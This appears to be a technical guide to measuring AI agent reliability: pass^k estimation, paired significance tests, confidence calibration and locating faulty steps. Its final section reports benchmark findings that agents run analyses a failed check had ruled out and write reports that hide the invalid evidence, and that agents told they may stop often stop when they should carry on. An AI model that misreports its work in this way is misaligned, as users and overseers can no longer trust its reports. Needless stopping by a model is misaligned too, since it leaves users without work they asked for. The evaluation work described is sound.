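Pass@k is the right measure when a sound checker, such as a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt. When every run has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds, pass^k is the better choice.

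Pass@10 and pass^10 can differ widely in real tests. Agent S3, a computer-use agent running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not in others.

Current models show the same gap on DMAIC-Bench, which has 48 tasks where the right course is to carry the analysis through to the end. GLM-5.3 made every graded decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 25 of these tasks (a pass@3 of 52%), but did so in all three attempts on only 13 (a pass^3 of 27%). GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 20 tasks and all three times on 17, so it ranks below GLM-5.3 by pass@3 but above it by pass^3.

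An agent needs to be tested more than once, even when the randomness is removed from the model's choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues removed it for every model that allowed this, and results still varied between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did the same, two small models became more reliable and a third became less reliable. For all three, the number of tasks solved in every run was still lower than the average number solved per run.

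### Why eight successes in ten runs say little

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one task. The standard estimate of pass^k from c successes in n runs is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Agarwal and colleagues use this example and read the result as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row are well served. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%.

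Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the difference. The standard estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single result can be far off. With a true success rate of 80%, ten runs can give these estimates:

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Standard estimate of pass^8 | Success rate to the power 8 |
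|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| Average | | 17% | 29% |

The standard estimate averages 17%, the correct value, although no single test can produce that number. Raising the measured success rate to the eighth power gives the correct value when a test has exactly eight successes, but it averages 29% because lucky tests raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it.

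Neither calculation gives a precise estimate from so few runs. After 8 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which puts pass^8 between 0.3% and 63%. Even with 16 runs, one more failure can change the estimate a lot. When Agarwal and colleagues' agent failed one of 16 runs of a task, its estimated pass^8 was 50%, and when it failed two, the estimate was 23%.

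Averaging over many tasks evens out these jumps in the standard estimate, but it doesn't remove the upward bias of the simpler calculation. A builder who can run each task only five times should therefore use the standard estimate, average it over all the tasks, and report pass^2 or pass^3 instead of pass^8.

### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents tested on the same tasks face the same mix of easy and hard ones, so a paired comparison can leave difficulty out. McNemar's test counts only the tasks on which the agents differ. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a task reliably solved if every run succeeds. If b tasks become reliably solved with the new agent and c tasks stop being so, the test statistic is

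(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the agents were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time.

Suppose a critic raises the number of reliably solved tasks from 50 to 58 out of 100. If it gained 10 tasks and lost 2, the statistic is 64/12, or 5.3, so the critic probably helps. If it gained 26 and lost 18, the statistic is 64/44, or 1.5, and chance could easily explain the same net gain of eight. With only 12 changed tasks, an exact calculation is safer. Twelve tosses of a fair coin split 10 to 2 or more unevenly 3.9% of the time, so the result is still evidence that the critic helps.

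The test can also show that a method helps one model but not another. On OSWorld, two rounds of refining the agent's plan gave GPT-5 a net gain of 27 reliably solved tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a net loss of 15 after one round, and after two rounds it was not clearly better or worse than at the start.

McNemar's test doesn't detect partial progress, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does, because it ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size. With clearer instructions, Kimi 2.5 reliably solved only nine more tasks on net, which could be chance, but its number of successes per task clearly rose.

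An invented comparison shows how the pieces fit together. Three agents each attempt ten tasks five times:

| Agent | Successes out of 5, tasks 1 to 10 | Average | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 58% | 3 | 8 |
| With critic | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 0 | 74% | 5 | 9 |
| Equal-cost baseline | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, 3, 1, 0 | 68% | 4 | 9 |

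The agent with the critic scores 16 points higher than the plain agent. The differences on the ten tasks are 0, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 0, and the standard error of their average is 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 31 points, so the critic probably helps. Treating the two sets of results as coming from different tasks would give a standard error of 17 points, too large to detect the gain.

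The critic scores 6 points higher than the equal-cost baseline, with a standard error of 6. The confidence interval runs from −8 to 20 points, so the test does not show that spending the money on criticism works better than spending it on more attempts. McNemar's test would not help, because the critic and the plain agent have different results on only four tasks.

### More tasks or more runs

Fifty runs of ten tasks are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of one task. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of an agent's average success rate is

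(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and v is the average of p(1 − p), the noise in a single run. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but running each task more times shrinks only the second.

In a simulated test with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points. The table applies the formula to different ways of dividing 400 runs among tasks. Like the simulation, it assumes that true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

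| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 80 | 5 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Adding a new task improves the estimate of the average success rate more than repeating an old one. But a single run per task cannot show whether the agent is consistent, so 80 tasks with five runs each is a reasonable compromise. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work. If they are all variations on one job, they provide less evidence than the same number of more varied tasks would.

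Published comparisons of self-critical agents often fall short of this standard. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) compared ReAct with Reflexion, which reflects on its failures, on 20 tasks and concluded that ReAct, the simpler agent, was more reliable under stress. With the original task wording, ReAct succeeded in 97.5% of its 80 runs and Reflexion in 96.3% of its 80, a difference of one run. With reworded tasks, ReAct succeeded in 90.0% and Reflexion in 86.3%, a difference of three runs. Gupta's conclusion might be right, but this test is too small to show it.

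An agent can also improve on average while getting worse at particular tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of the tasks, some of them probably by chance. A builder should read through the tasks where the agent did worse, because the failures may share a cause, such as a critic that always rejects one kind of correct answer.

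### Four kinds of reliability

Success rates do not show how an agent behaves when conditions change, or how much harm its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics. These are the main formulas:

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task end the same way each time? | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
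| Robustness | Does the agent cope with rewording, tool failures and changed formats? | accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations) |

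The consistency score also depends on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and showed almost no gain on GAIA. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

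The formula for consistency explains part of this result, because an agent that fails every time scores as high as one that succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs on every task scores 0.64, while one that succeeds in 80% scores only 0.36. Most users would still prefer the second agent, whose pass^5 is 33% instead of practically zero. Newer models may therefore be much more useful than older ones, even though the study shows that they remain erratic. A builder should report pass^k next to the consistency score. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each.

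### Confidence as a trigger for a critique

If an agent's confidence ratings showed which of its runs had failed, the harness could send only those to a critic. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, then measured the ratings' calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds in 80% of the runs it rates at 80%. Discrimination is how well the ratings rank successes above failures, which they measured as an AUROC.

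An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its failures from its successes, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. Agent A rates every run at 70%, which is perfect calibration, but its ratings can't be used to identify the failed runs. Agent B rates its successes at 95% and its failures at 90%. It is badly overconfident about its failures, but a threshold of 92% would identify all of them. The main predictability formula gives A the higher score, 0.79 against 0.76, although only B's ratings could be used to select the failed runs for critique.

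Discrimination matters because a critic helps most where failures are common. In the earlier example, the agent failed 20 of 100 tasks, and a critic that repaired 15% of failures and spoiled 5% of correct answers left it with one fewer success. If the critic reviews only the 30 least confident runs, and these include 15 of the 20 failures, it repairs 2.25 answers and spoils 0.75 on average, for a net gain of 1.5.

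Newer models were mostly better calibrated, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse than older ones. Builders therefore can't assume a newer model's confidence will be a good trigger, and should measure discrimination on their agent's own tasks. Even good discrimination may not be enough, since Vasudev and colleagues' critic was accurate but mostly harmful.

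### Finding the step where an error began

When the new agent fails a task, the builder needs to know which step to fix. Asking a model to read the log takes the least work but isn't dependable. In AgentHallu, the best model identified the faulty step 41.1% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Reading the log one step at a time raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

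Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models tested averaged 11.6% accuracy on them, and the best reached 19.4%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

The judges also struggled to tell whether a run contained any hallucination. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, but 64% of the runs contained one, so always answering yes would have been right almost as often.

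These figures probably understate how well model judges would do on ordinary logs, because Liu and colleagues had four models judge every run beforehand and dropped the easy cases, on which all four agreed. The judges were also models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 78% of cases. Still, a builder should treat a model's choice of step as a suggestion to check. In DMAIC-Bench, three model judges agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another about how often reports relied on invalid evidence.

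Rerunning the agent from saved points gives stronger evidence. Agarwal and colleagues' test system saves the full state of a simulation at each required stage and runs the agent eight times from each saved state. On a task about refund eligibility, only three of the eight runs from the first stage succeeded, although the agent had passed the ordinary test. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

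A builder can use the same method to locate a fault. Suppose the ports job ends with 8.2 million passengers instead of 8.5 million because the query in step 5 left out the year. Continuations from the state after step 4 mostly reach 8.5 million, and those from the state after step 5 mostly reach 8.2 million, so the fault lies in step 5. The builder can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which means testing at most four points in a 12-step run. If many continuations from before step 5 also leave out the year, the error is systematic and the prompt for that step needs changing. This method works only in a test environment that the harness can reset, because a payment that has already gone out can't be rerun.

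### What the agent reports about its own work

An agent can also mislead its user about how the work went. DMAIC-Bench tests this with analyses that are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. Each task has matched versions, and the check succeeds in one version and fails in another at the same point in the work. Across 13 models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when the check succeeded and 19% when it failed. In 174 of the wrong decisions, the agent's record listed the failed check before the analysis that the failure ruled out.

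An agent that runs an invalid analysis may still describe it honestly. In one task, circuit-board inspectors disagreed too much for their reject counts to be meaningful. GPT-6 Astra reported that the inspection was unreliable, but calculated the reject rate anyway and labelled one resulting index "not a capability certification". The automatic score counted the calculation as an error, though a manager reading the report would have been warned.

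Peng and colleagues had experts read a sample of reports from 11 agents without knowing the agents' scores. Where a check had failed, the experts estimated that 47% of the reports relied on the invalid evidence (confidence interval 31% to 61%). Such a report can look complete and professional, so a grader that reads only the report may give it full marks.

Telling agents that they may stop can also make them stop when they should carry on. When the instructions said that a justified early stop counted as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct decisions to carry on fell from 82% to 67%. A test set needs both tasks where the agent should stop and tasks where it should carry on, or a builder will mistake an agent that gives up too easily for a careful one.

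For the ports job, one test task could use a version of port C's website that gives passenger numbers only for January to June. The agent should report that no full-year count is available, and should fail if it gives a total of 8.3 million without saying that this is an estimate. During this test, the harness, not the agent, should log every failed search, unopened page and skipped step. The grader can then count how many of those that affected the result are missing from the report.
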